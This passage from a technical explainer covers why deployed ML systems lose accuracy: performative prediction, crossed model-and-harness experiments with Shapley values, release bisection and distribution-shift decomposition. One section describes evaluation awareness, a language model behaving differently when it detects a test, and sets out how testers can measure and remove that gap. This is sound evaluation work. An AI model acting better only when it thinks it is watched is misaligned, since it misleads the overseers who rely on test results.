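Difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation in these groups, because the correlation was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong. For randomly chosen images, it was strongly positive. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the models used in the search and those used in the check had different basic designs, which is evidence that the result is not limited to one kind of model.

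The MIT article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The published correlations support a weaker claim. A correlation of −0.60 means that models with better average performance tended to do worse on the subset, but the best model on average did not necessarily come last. The search also selected particular images, and the check tested new models on those same images. A hospital still needs a way to recognise whether a new patient belongs to the affected group, and the researchers had only limited success in describing the groups they found.

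The results may also not apply to newer general-purpose models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on both images and text, but not for the specific task, and found positive correlations on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both settings may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

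### Predictions that change their own data

An AI system can change its own environment because people act on its output. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which lead drivers to choose other routes and so change the traffic.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They measure a model's performance by its performative risk,

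PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ, z) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the model, z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people use model θ. In ordinary risk, the distribution does not depend on the model.

Suppose the retailer uses a program to forecast what share of its parcels will arrive late, and hires extra drivers according to the forecast. Without extra drivers, 40% of parcels would be late. Each percentage point in the forecast leads the retailer to hire enough drivers to prevent half a point of late parcels, so

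actual late rate = 40% − 0.5 × forecast.

The first forecast comes from old records, and the second comes from a program retrained on the results of the first.

| Step | Forecast | Actual late rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 − 20 = 20% | 20 points too high |
| 2 | 20% | 40 − 10 = 30% | 10 points too low |

The first forecast matched past data but turned out wrong because the retailer acted on it by adding drivers. The retrained forecast was then too low because it was trained on good results that depended on those extra drivers.

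If the retailer keeps retraining, the error halves each time and the forecast approaches 26.7%, where it matches the actual late rate and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. Retraining does not always reach a stable point. If each point in the forecast prevented a full point of late parcels, a forecast of 40% would produce no late parcels, the next forecast would be 0%, and the late rate would go back to 40%. The forecast would keep alternating between 40% and 0%. Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which retraining settles at a stable point, and show that the loss there is close to the lowest possible.

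The stable forecast may not have the lowest performative risk. In this example, its average Brier loss per parcel is 0.196. A forecast of 32.5% would have a lower loss, 0.189, although only 23.8% of parcels would then be late. The exaggerated forecast leads the retailer to hire more drivers, which makes late parcels rarer and each parcel's outcome easier to predict. A program trained to minimise performative risk could therefore learn to give forecasts that are wrong on average.

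Accuracy can also conflict with the purpose of the forecast. The first forecast had the largest error but led to the fewest late parcels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the aim of predicting a medical condition is often to prevent it.

 *When Predictions Shape Reality* also warns that acting on predictions in this way can make a model's measured performance worse.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent eight of the cases, the records will show only 12 correct alerts, and the model will look less accurate than it is. A new model trained on those records could also underestimate such patients' risk of sepsis without early treatment.

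Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to order both, so some patients may meet the definition because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from the original version.

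Users' skills can change too. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which radiologists who relied too heavily on computer readings of mammograms became worse at detecting disease. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, warn that deploying a system can change working practices and so create dangerous feedback loops, and give predictive policing as an example. The message assistant could have a milder version of this problem. If customers learn that it handles simple questions well and start to rely on it for complicated ones, its success rate will fall.

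### Evaluation awareness

A language model can also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as invented names or unusually tidy problems. This is called evaluation awareness, though the term does not imply that the model is conscious. The model's test results may therefore not carry over to real use.

Suppose the retailer tests whether the assistant refuses refunds that its policy does not allow. Let g be the share of test messages that the assistant treats as a test, and h the share of real messages that it treats as one. It follows the policy at rate a when it treats a message as a test and at rate b when it does not. If a and b are the same in both settings, then

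test score − score in real use = (g − h) × (a − b).

With g = 60%, h = 10%, a = 98% and b = 80%, the assistant scores 90.8% on the test and 81.8% in real use. The gap is 0.5 × 0.18, or 9 percentage points.

The formula also shows that results aren't necessarily misleading just because the assistant often recognises tests. If it recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless, a would equal b and the gap would be zero. A low recognition rate can be falsely reassuring if testers measure it by how often a model writes that it may be in a test, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. It can also mention a clue that doesn't affect what it does next.

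Testers can estimate a − b by changing only the clues. They might give the assistant each of many refund requests twice, once with an obviously invented order number and once with a realistic one. If it follows the policy more often with the invented numbers, the clue probably affects its behaviour. Comparing the messages it calls tests with the rest is less reliable, because the first group may also be easier.

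Testers can also remove clues by using stored customer messages in the same format as live ones. This works well for a system that files messages. It is harder for an agent that can issue refunds, because testers have to replace the real payment system with an imitation, and any difference between the two could be another clue.

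## Separating the sources by rerunning tests

If the retailer has kept the old version of every component, its engineers can rerun the launch test, switching one component between its old and new versions while holding everything else fixed. They repeat each run several times and check whether the score changes by more than the noise floor.

The engineers should test every combination on the same messages and shuffle the order of the runs. If they ran the old model on a quiet morning and the new one on a busy afternoon, they could mistake a slow server for a worse model.

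### Two components, four scores

Suppose the test messages and the grading have not changed, but the vendor has replaced the model and the retailer has moved the assistant to new software. The engineers test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new software.

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 86% |
| New model | 88% | 78% |

The total fall is 12 points, but each component's share depends on the order of the changes. If the engineers change the model first, the model accounts for 2 points and the environment for 10. If they change the environment first, the environment accounts for 4 points and the model for 8.

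The Shapley value, originally a way to divide gains among people who cooperate, averages each source's effect over all possible orders of changing the sources. The model's share is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points and the environment's is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the same average to divide a change in a model's performance among changes in different parts of its data.

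Made separately, the two changes lower the score by a total of 2 + 4 = 6 points, but together they lower it by 12. The other 6 points come from an interaction that occurs only when both components are new. For example, the new model may write longer replies, and the new software may cut replies off at a fixed length. The limit would then spoil a few of the old model's replies and many more of the new model's.

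The Shapley value hides the interaction by splitting it equally between the components. If the new model had scored 85% in the old environment and the old model had scored 83% in the new one, there would be no interaction, but the shares would still be 5 and 7, even though the best repair would have a different result.

| Repair | Score in the example | Score without an interaction |
|---|---|---|
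| Restore the old model only | 86% | 83% |
| Restore the old environment only | 88% | 85% |

In the example, restoring the environment recovers 10 points, not 7. The retailer should therefore choose a repair by comparing each option with the present system. The Shapley value is more useful for summarising the change as figures that add up to the total.

Changing one component at a time can miss the causes. If the score falls to 78% only when both components are new, an engineer who starts from the launch version and changes only one will see no effect. If either new component is enough to lower the score to 78%, an engineer who starts from the present version and restores only one will see no improvement. Testing all four combinations reveals either situation.

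The interaction is harder to measure than the shares. If the standard deviation of a single run is 0.9 points, as in the noise-floor example, one run of each combination gives a standard error of 0.9 points for each Shapley value and 1.8 for the interaction. An interaction of 6 points would still be detectable, but the 2-point gap between 90% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The engineers would need about four runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

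### Crossed experiments on agents

Researchers have run larger versions of this design, in which every model runs in every harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five language models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, or 8,025 attempts in total. On average across four kinds of task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, differences between harnesses for 12%, interactions between model and harness for 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%.

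The researchers also built their own harness and switched off one part at a time. Without the planning tool, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the browser tasks fell by 18 percentage points, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did as well as before. Testing this change on only one of the models would not have predicted its effect on the other.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model in long tasks. They ran each combination of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times that between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports almost the opposite. After adjusting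 for each benchmark's difficulty, the range across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses.

Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar leaderboard scores, and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. The differences between their models may also be due to chance. If their agents varied from run to run as much as the median agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, three equally good models would typically show a spread of about 4 points. The harness effects are too large to be explained this way. But the ratio of 7.8 depends on a model variance that could be mostly noise, so the retailer cannot use it to estimate the shares for its own assistant.

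An interaction can also reverse an effect. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional agent components on questions that require several facts. In one run with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, adding instructions to reason step by step lowered the score of an agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.217, but raised the score of an agent with tools and self-review from 0.212 to 0.271.

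Averaged over ten runs, the changes were −0.018 and +0.027. Their directions stayed the same, but the interaction shrank from 0.126 to 0.045. A single run of each combination can therefore greatly exaggerate an interaction.

### Four sources and sixteen combinations

With four sources, each either old or new, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations and 24 possible orders of change. The Shapley value of source i is

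φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

Here n is the number of sources, S is any set of sources that excludes i, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the fall in the score when the sources in S are new and the rest are old. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S change before i.

*Who's the MVP?* (2025) describes this approach for agents, replacing default modules with test versions in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each extra component. Running all 16 combinations four times on 500 messages would require 32,000 answers. If only the scoring of the test data differs, the engineers need half as many answers, because they can grade each one under both the old and new rules.

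A fractional design tests only some of the combinations. With four sources, the engineers could test the eight combinations in which zero, two or four sources are new. For each source, they subtract the average score of the four combinations where it is new from the average of the four where it is old. If no interaction involves more than two sources, these differences equal the Shapley values they would get from testing all sixteen combinations.

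Running only eight combinations makes interactions harder to identify. In this design, an interaction between the model and the environment can't be distinguished from one between the training data and the test data. If the results suggest a large interaction, the engineers have to run some of the remaining combinations to find out which pair is responsible.

When there are more changes, engineers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, as *DAAF* (2026) does for edits to agent systems. A large value does not always mean a component is particularly good. *SkillShapley* (2026) warns that when steps depend heavily on one another, removing one may make the whole process collapse. For example, a program that passes messages to the assistant would have a large Shapley value only because nothing works without it.

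### Why training data and model cannot be crossed freely

Training data act only through the model's weights, so engineers cannot combine new training data with the old weights. They therefore cannot test all sixteen combinations, which would require setting each source to old or new independently.

The vendor can instead cross the data with the training method, which includes the starting weights and the training program.

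| | Old training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The launch model | Requires a new training run |
| New data | Requires a new training run | The present model |

Each cell needs several versions trained with different seeds, which is practical only for small fine-tuning jobs.

The retailer has access only to the launch model and the present one, so it should treat the training data and the weights as a single source. That leaves three sources and eight combinations. Some other model changes, such as a change in numerical precision, are easier to test separately, because the vendor can run either set of weights at either precision.

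The usual Shapley formula also assumes that every combination is possible. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) handles prompts in which some components exclude others by averaging only over combinations that can occur. The vendor would need a similar adjustment if it could not afford both extra training runs, but the resulting shares would then be defined differently.

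### Searching releases by halving

Restoring the whole old environment can show that something in the environment lowered the score, but not which change did. Suppose the retailer has released 64 versions of its software since launch. The engineers keep the new model and test it with release 32. If the score is still good, they search the later releases; if not, they search the earlier ones. By halving the remaining releases each time, they can find the one where the score fell in six tests.

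*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a debugger update that changed 178,000 lines of code and stopped the debugger from working properly with another program. An automated search by halving, which programmers call bisection, found the one responsible change within a few hours.

Zeller's method also handles changes that cause a failure only in combination. If each half of the changes works on its own, the search keeps one half in place while dividing the other, then does the reverse. If some combinations don't run at all, as may happen when new software requires a new database, the method tries smaller groups of changes.

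Noise can send the search in the wrong direction. In the two-by-two example, the engineers could call a release good if it scored above 83%, halfway between 88% and 78%. This would work well with 500 messages. With only 50, the standard deviation of a run would be about 2.8 points, and about 4% of tests would send the search into the wrong half, so about one search in five would end at the wrong release.

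Repeating every test makes such errors less likely, but Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, found that accuracy levelled off while the computing required kept rising. Their method instead gives each release a probability of being the cause, and allows for the possibility that none of them is. They evaluated it on more than 13,000 broken tests at Google.

Suppose there are three releases, and the cause is equally likely to be release 1, release 2, release 3 or none of them, at 25% each. The test fails 20% of the time even when the software is sound. If it fails on release 2, the probabilities for releases 1 and 2 rise to 42% each, while those for release 3 and for no cause fall to 8% each. A pass rules out releases 1 and 2, under the method's assumption that a real fault makes the test fail every time.

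That assumption does not suit a fault that only makes mistakes more common. *Git Bayesect*, by the developer hauntsaninja, describes a related method for finding when a failure rate changed, even if nobody knows the old and new rates.

Engineers can also start with the releases most likely to have caused the problem. *BISCEPTER* (2026) reports that in three large software systems, half of all bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. Using such patterns reduced search steps by 26% on average. These were ordinary software bugs, so the retailer should check whether its own past problems followed the same pattern.

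Halving works best when one release caused the whole fall. If five releases each cost 2 points, the search will find only the one that took the score below 83%. First testing a few releases from across the period would show whether the score fell suddenly or gradually.

### What to store beforehand

These tests work only if someone saved the old versions before the problem appeared. *Flake bisect*, a guide from the developers of V8, Google's JavaScript engine, explains that their search uses stored builds and fails if the older ones are no longer available. The retailer should keep the following.

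| Component | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version and its settings, or the weights and serving software if the model is open |
| Test data | Every message, reference answer, grading program and judge version, unchanged since launch |
| Harness and instructions | Every version of the code, system prompt and tool descriptions, with release dates |
| Tools and computers | Container images, a copy of the test database, and the limits on memory and time |
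| Live use | Logs of the full input to the model, tool results, answers, times and component versions |

A container image is a saved copy of a program together with the libraries and files it needs to run. It does not include outside services that the program contacts over the internet, so engineers also have to record those services' responses. Pinning the model to a dated version prevents announced updates from changing the test, but the vendor may still retire that version.

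Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card", a fuller checklist for agents that includes the rules for shortening the context, retrying failed steps, checking outputs and asking for human approval. Scott (2025), in *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild*, recommends keeping records of what users actually saw, because a good recommendation can still fail if the website displays it wrongly. The vendor should also keep its training datasets, training code and random seeds, which the retailer usually cannot obtain.

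### When an old version is missing

Suppose the vendor has retired the old model. The retailer still has the 90% launch score and can test the new model in both environments, which gives it three of the four scores in the two-by-two table. It can calculate that changing the model lowered the score by 2 points in the old environment and that changing the environment then lowered it by another 10. But without the old model's score in the new environment, 86%, it cannot measure the interaction or calculate the Shapley values.

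A stand-in model that the retailer has kept can provide an estimate, as a reference model does when a test changes. The estimate could be far off, because the same change of environment can affect models very differently. In the example, the new environment lowers the old model's score by 4 points and the new model's by 10. If the scoring changes, the engineers can just regrade the retired model's stored answers.

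The old environment may be impossible to recreate if it included live websites, former policies or customers with different habits. The retailer then lacks the 88% score. It can still run both models in the present environment and find that the new one is 8 points worse there. With live customers, it can do this through an A/B test, which randomly assigns each customer to one of the two models. Scott recommends this design for measuring whether an online clothing shop's size-recommendation tool reduces returns.

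Engineers can also replay logged messages and tool results to recreate some of the past conditions. But when the assistant looks up orders, the new model may request a record that the old one never did, and the log will contain no reply. Testing only on messages where both models made the same requests could leave out the difficult cases.

A provider that discloses nothing may change the model at any time, and the retailer may have no way to restore the earlier version. The retailer can still hold its own software, instructions and database fixed and send the same test messages at regular intervals. If the score changes by more than the noise floor, the cause is on the provider's side. It could be a change to the weights, a hidden system prompt or the servers, and outside tests usually cannot show which.

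The retailer can run an open model on its own computers as a control. If the scores of both the open model and the provider's model fall at the same time, the retailer should suspect its own test setup. If only the provider's score falls, the fault is probably the provider's. The control must use the same harness and tools, or its score could stay the same despite a fault in them.

### An order for the tests

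The retailer can start with tests that need few or no new answers and leave retraining until last.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regrade the stored launch answers with the present reference answers and grading program | Still 90% | A change in scoring |
| 2. Run the present system at least twice on the launch messages | Still about 78% | Different test messages as the main cause, and chance if the gap is well above the noise floor |
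| 3. Restore the old environment and keep the new model | No improvement | A repair that restores only the environment |
| 4. Restore the old model and keep the new environment | No improvement | A repair that restores only the model |
| 5. Restore both | Back to 90% | Any major cause outside the restored components |
| 6. Search the releases of the responsible component by halving | One release lowers the score | The other releases as the main cause |
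| 7. Ask the vendor to cross the training data with the training method | New data make no difference under either method | The new training data |

The new grading can be correct even if the score in test 1 falls. If the retailer shortened its returns period and the testers updated the reference answers, some answers from launch would now be out of date. The cause would then be the policy change, which is part of the environment.

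If test 2 gives about 90%, the current system still does well on the launch messages, and the engineers should look at how the newer messages differ. They should also consider whether the launch messages ended up in the vendor's training data, which could inflate the score.

Tests 3 and 4 may both show no improvement if either new component alone is enough to cause the fall, so the engineers should run test 5 even after two negative results. If restoring both components does not bring the score back to 90%, something else has changed, such as an outside service or the provider's servers. Until the engineers find that change, halving the retailer's own releases would waste time.

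## Separating the sources from records alone

When nobody can rerun the old conditions, the retailer may still have a log of messages and replies, along with staff checks of whether some replies were right. Analysts can use these records to estimate how much of a rise in errors came from a different mix of messages and how much from worse results on the same kinds of message. These estimates require assumptions that a rerun does not.

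### Dividing a rise in errors

Suppose the model has stayed the same, and staff checks give these results for two periods.

| Messages | Old share | New share | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Long | 30% | 60% | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rate rose 10.5 points, from 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5% to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%. Customers sent more long messages, which were always harder, and the assistant also got worse at them. The size of the second effect depends on which mix of messages analysts use to calculate it. Ten extra points of error on long messages add 3 points to the overall rate at the old mix, where 30% of messages are long, and 6 points at the new mix, where 60% are.

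Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure it on a "shared distribution", a mix that favours inputs common in both periods. If p(x) is the old share of messages of type x and q(x) is the new share, the shared share is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) ).

For short messages this is 0.7 × 0.4 / 1.1 = 0.255, and for long messages it is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.2. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives a shared mix of 56% short and 44% long messages. The analysts can now go from the old situation to the new one in three steps.

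| Mix of messages | Error rates | Overall error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (70/30) | Old | 9.5% | – |
| Shared (56/44) | Old | 11.6% | 2.1 points |
| Shared (56/44) | New | 16.0% | 4.4 points |
| New (40/60) | New | 20.0% | 4.0 points |

In general, write r_old(x) and r_new(x) for the average loss on inputs of type x in each period, and E_p, E_s and E_q for averages over the old, shared and new mixes. The total change is then

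( E_s[r_old] − E_p[r_old] ) + E_s[r_new − r_old] + ( E_q[r_new] − E_s[r_new] ).

The intermediate averages cancel, so the three steps always add up to the total. The middle step is the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and the other two are effects of a changed mix. Cai and colleagues say the split between the two mix steps can be somewhat arbitrary, so the retailer should mainly compare the sum of those two steps, 6.1 points, with the 4.4 points for the changed relation.

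The shared distribution can be defined in other ways. If we take the smaller of p(x) and q(x) for each type, the mix is 57/43 and the changed relation accounts for 4.3 points, almost the same answer.

### Estimating the split from real records

Real messages do not fall into two neat types, but analysts can still find the shared mix by training a classifier to estimate the probability that a message is new. If it learns from equal numbers of old and new messages, the ideal estimate is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Weighting each old message by this probability produces the shared mix, as does weighting each new message by the probability that it is old. In the example, old short messages get a weight of 0.36 and old long ones 0.67, so 700 short and 300 long messages count as 255 and 200, or 56% and 44%.

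Cai and colleagues used this method to find out why DANN, a technique for coping with new data, had failed on a task of classifying land use in satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. DANN trains a neural network so that its internal features look alike for old and new images. The table breaks down the loss of accuracy for DANN and for a network with standard training, using each network's own features as the inputs x.

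| Step | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed relation | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Shared mix to new mix | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Total | 7.4 points | 7.0 points |

DANN reduced the effect of a changed mix from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But its features now related to land use differently in the two periods, and the total loss was almost as large as before.

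### Variables missing from the records

A missing variable can make a change in the mix look like a change in the relation, as with fever and COVID-19 at the Michigan hospital. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this by removing education level from census data and training a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall (standard error about 1 point) to a changed relation and about 2 points to a changed mix of people.

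When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, it reached 70% in Maryland. The large middle step was a useful warning, but it could not show which variable was missing. The researchers knew because they had removed it themselves. The retailer's analysts would have to think of possible missing variables, such as the customer's country, and check whether adding them to the records shrinks the middle step.

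The steps are also an imperfect guide to repairs. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The largest step, 5.2 points, was from the shared mix to the new mix, which Cai and colleagues associate with a need to collect more data. But giving people over 25 in the existing data more weight during training raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

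### Too little overlap

The method can compare old and new error rates only for kinds of input that occur in both periods. If the launch records contain no long messages, the method can't determine whether the assistant has become worse at handling them.

A small overlap can be more misleading, because the method still gives an answer. Suppose only 1% of old messages were long, and the other figures in the example stay the same. The overall error rate rises from 5.15% to 20%, or 14.85 points. The shared mix is 3% long, so the steps are 0.35, 0.33 and 14.17 points. The changed relation appears to add only 0.33 points, although the extra errors on long messages add 6 points at the new mix. The final step includes almost all of that effect.

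The error rates would also be uncertain. A log of 1,000 old messages would include about ten long ones, and an error rate of 20% based on ten messages has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Before relying on the split, analysts should therefore check how many old and new messages the classifier cannot easily tell apart.

### Shares for the parts of a causal graph

A split into mix and relation is coarse when many variables can change. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph to divide the change further. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For patients in intensive care, a simple graph could have arrows from age to vital signs, and from both of these to death. The probability of a patient's record is then

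P(age) × P(vital signs | age) × P(death | age, vital signs).

Each factor is a mechanism, and any of the three can change while the others stay the same. If the patients become older, their vital signs will change too, but P(vital signs | age) may not. A method that looked at each variable separately would report two changes, although in the graph a change in the age distribution is enough to explain both.

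To estimate the model's average loss if only the ages changed, analysts reweight the old records to match the new age distribution and average the loss over them. If older patients make up 20% of the old records and 50% of the new ones, each older patient's record counts 2.5 times and each younger patient's 0.625 times. They repeat this for every combination of old and new mechanisms, then calculate Shapley values as they would for a crossed experiment. For the short and long messages, this attributes 6.0 points to the mix and 4.5 to the relation, close to the 6.1 and 4.4 from the shared distribution.

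The method makes three main assumptions:

1. The analysts know the graph, and the records include every variable in it.
2. The mechanisms can change independently of one another.
3. Every value that a mechanism produces in the new setting could also occur in the old one.

The third assumption is stricter than the overlap that the shared distribution requires. Reweighting old records cannot represent a kind of patient that does not appear in them, even if the old kinds remain common.

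Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between such regions, so the researchers removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger shift. The model's Brier loss rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

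Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the rise in loss by 36.6%. It also worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients, or on both regions' data together. This is good evidence that age mattered, as the researchers had arranged. But they had no independent way to check the other 70% of the attribution. The graph was also an assumption, based on earlier research.

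The wrong graph can give the wrong shares even when the data are perfect. In the earlier example, when returns rose from 10% to 30% of messages, the chance that "Where is my money?" concerned a return rose from one half to three quarters. If the reason for writing determines the words, only one mechanism has changed, the frequency of each reason. If an analyst draws the arrow from the words to the reason, the graph still fits the same records, but two mechanisms seem to have changed, the frequency of the words and the relation between words and reasons.

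Zhang and colleagues point out that data alone generally cannot determine which way an arrow in a causal graph should point. In a simulation where only the relation between input and outcome changed, the inputs' share of the change was zero under the correct graph, but under the reversed graph both mechanisms had a share.

### Late or missing outcomes

Both methods need true outcomes for new cases, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Without outcomes, analysts can estimate the error rate only if they assume that some pattern in the old data still holds. They could assume covariate shift or label shift, but either assumption may be wrong when inputs and outcomes change together.

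Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the outcome and a few input features to change together. They call this sparse joint shift. The remaining features must keep the same distribution for each combination of the outcome and the shifted features:

P_new(other features | shifted features, outcome) = P_old(other features | shifted features, outcome).

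Suppose a model predicts who will test positive for COVID-19. In the old data, 40% of older people test positive. Of those who do, 70% have a cough, compared with 20% of those who test negative, so 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of older people have a cough. In the new data, nobody knows the test results yet, but 60% of older people have a cough. If those who test positive and those who test negative still cough at the same rates, the new positive rate y satisfies 0.7y + 0.2(1 − y) = 0.6, so y is 80%. The same calculation for younger people may give a different rate, which is how the method can detect that age and infection have shifted together.

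Their method, SEES, does this for many features at once. It looks for a small set of shifted features and a set of weights that make the old records resemble the new inputs. In the example, each older person who tested positive would get a weight of 2, and each who tested negative a weight of 1/3. The model's error rate on the weighted old records is the estimate of its error rate on the new data.

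The calculation fails if coughing is equally common with and without infection, because the number of coughs then doesn't depend on the number of infections. It also fails if a new variant causes more coughing, and nobody could discover this error from the unlabelled records. For example, if 90% of infected people now cough and the positive rate is still 40%, then 48% of older people will have a cough, and the calculation will wrongly put the positive rate at 56%.

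Chen and colleagues tested SEES on real COVID-19 records, which they resampled so that the positive rate rose from 40% to 80% for older people and to 50% for younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points, and SEES estimated 16.7. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. But they built this shift to satisfy the assumption behind SEES, so real changes are a harder test. The next table gives root-mean-square errors on data split by US state or by year.

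| Data | SEES, two versions | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 and 3.0 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Income | 1.9 and 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Insurance | 1.7 and 2.2 points | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |

The paper's headline error reduction of up to 66% comes from comparing the 1.7 and 5.0 in the last row. On the same data, one version of SEES did slightly better than the label-shift method, and the other did slightly worse.

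The retailer would probably do better to have staff check a random sample of recent replies. If they check 300 and find that 80% are right, the standard error is 2.3 points. This is about as precise as SEES and needs no assumption about how the messages changed. SEES is more useful for the bank, which has to wait for its borrowers to repay.

The random choice is important because the outcomes that get recorded are often not a random sample. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies are wrong and customers complain about half of the wrong ones, so the log contains 50 errors per 1,000 replies. If the retailer then adds a complaint button and customers report 80% of wrong replies, the log contains 80 errors per 1,000, although the assistant is no worse. None of the methods above can correct for this unless the records also include how likely each error was to be reported.

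### Outside events that look like internal faults

A statistical method can show that an input changed but not whether the change happened in the world or in the software that recorded it. Suppose a shop's records show a 30% drop in customers' activity. Customers may be visiting less, or a program may be failing to read 30% of the log. Either would change the data before it reaches the model, so everything the model calculates from the data could change in the same way.

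Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing one causal graph that covers the world, the data pipeline, the model and the decisions based on its output. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and chooses promotions to keep them. If the ranking of promotions suddenly changes, the investigators work backwards:

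1. They compare the main outputs of each part of the system. If the predictions changed but the data going into the model did not, they look at the software that runs the model. If the incoming data changed too, they look at the data pipeline.
2. Within that part, they check recorded conditions such as the model version, the number of reading errors and the age of each table. If reading errors rose when activity fell, they have probably found the cause.
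3. If the earliest recorded data had already changed and no internal condition explains it, they turn to the outside world. A service outage or a younger group of customers might account for the drop.
4. If no recorded outside factor explains it either, they conclude that they cannot determine the cause. It may be an internal fault that nobody measured or an outside event that nobody recorded.

The last result stops a team from blaming customers merely because its own checks found nothing. The map also shows which team should investigate first when several teams each run one part of the system.

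The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Leest and colleagues list simulations and trials in working systems as future research. A full map would require a company to trace each decision back through the model to the individual records behind it, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Like any other causal graph, the map can also be wrong. If it lacks an arrow from a public holiday to customers' activity, a normal holiday could look like a fault.

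### Model and environment changing together

The shared-distribution method assumes a fixed model. If the vendor replaced the model between the two periods, the 4.4 points attributed to a changed relation could come from the new model, a new returns policy or both, and the records would look the same in each case.

The dates of the changes can sometimes separate the sources. For example, the vendor might have replaced the model on 1 June and the retailer might have changed its policy on 1 July.

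| Month | Model | Returns policy | Error rate on long messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Old | Old | 20% |
| June | New | Old | 22% |
| July | New | New | 30% |

If nothing else changed, the new model added 2 points and the new policy then added 8. But the records contain no month with the old model and the new policy, so analysts cannot measure any interaction between the two changes. If both changes had happened on the same day, the retailer could not have separated their effects at all.

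To help separate the sources, the retailer could avoid changing its own software or policy in the same week as an announced model update. It could also track the endpoint's outputs, as in the monitoring studies of model providers, to find out when an unannounced update happened. An A/B test of the new model would make the comparison much stronger, because the log would contain both models under the same conditions.

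### What organisations record

Many organisations do not keep the records that these methods need. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run machine-learning systems in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. The table shows how many of the groups described keeping each kind of record.

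| Record | Groups |
|---|---|
| Summaries of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Summaries of the inputs it received | 5 |
| Summaries of later outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Groupings by outside factors, such as type of device | 3 |
| A graph of the steps that produced the data | 2 |
| The version of the rules that turn predictions into decisions | 1 |

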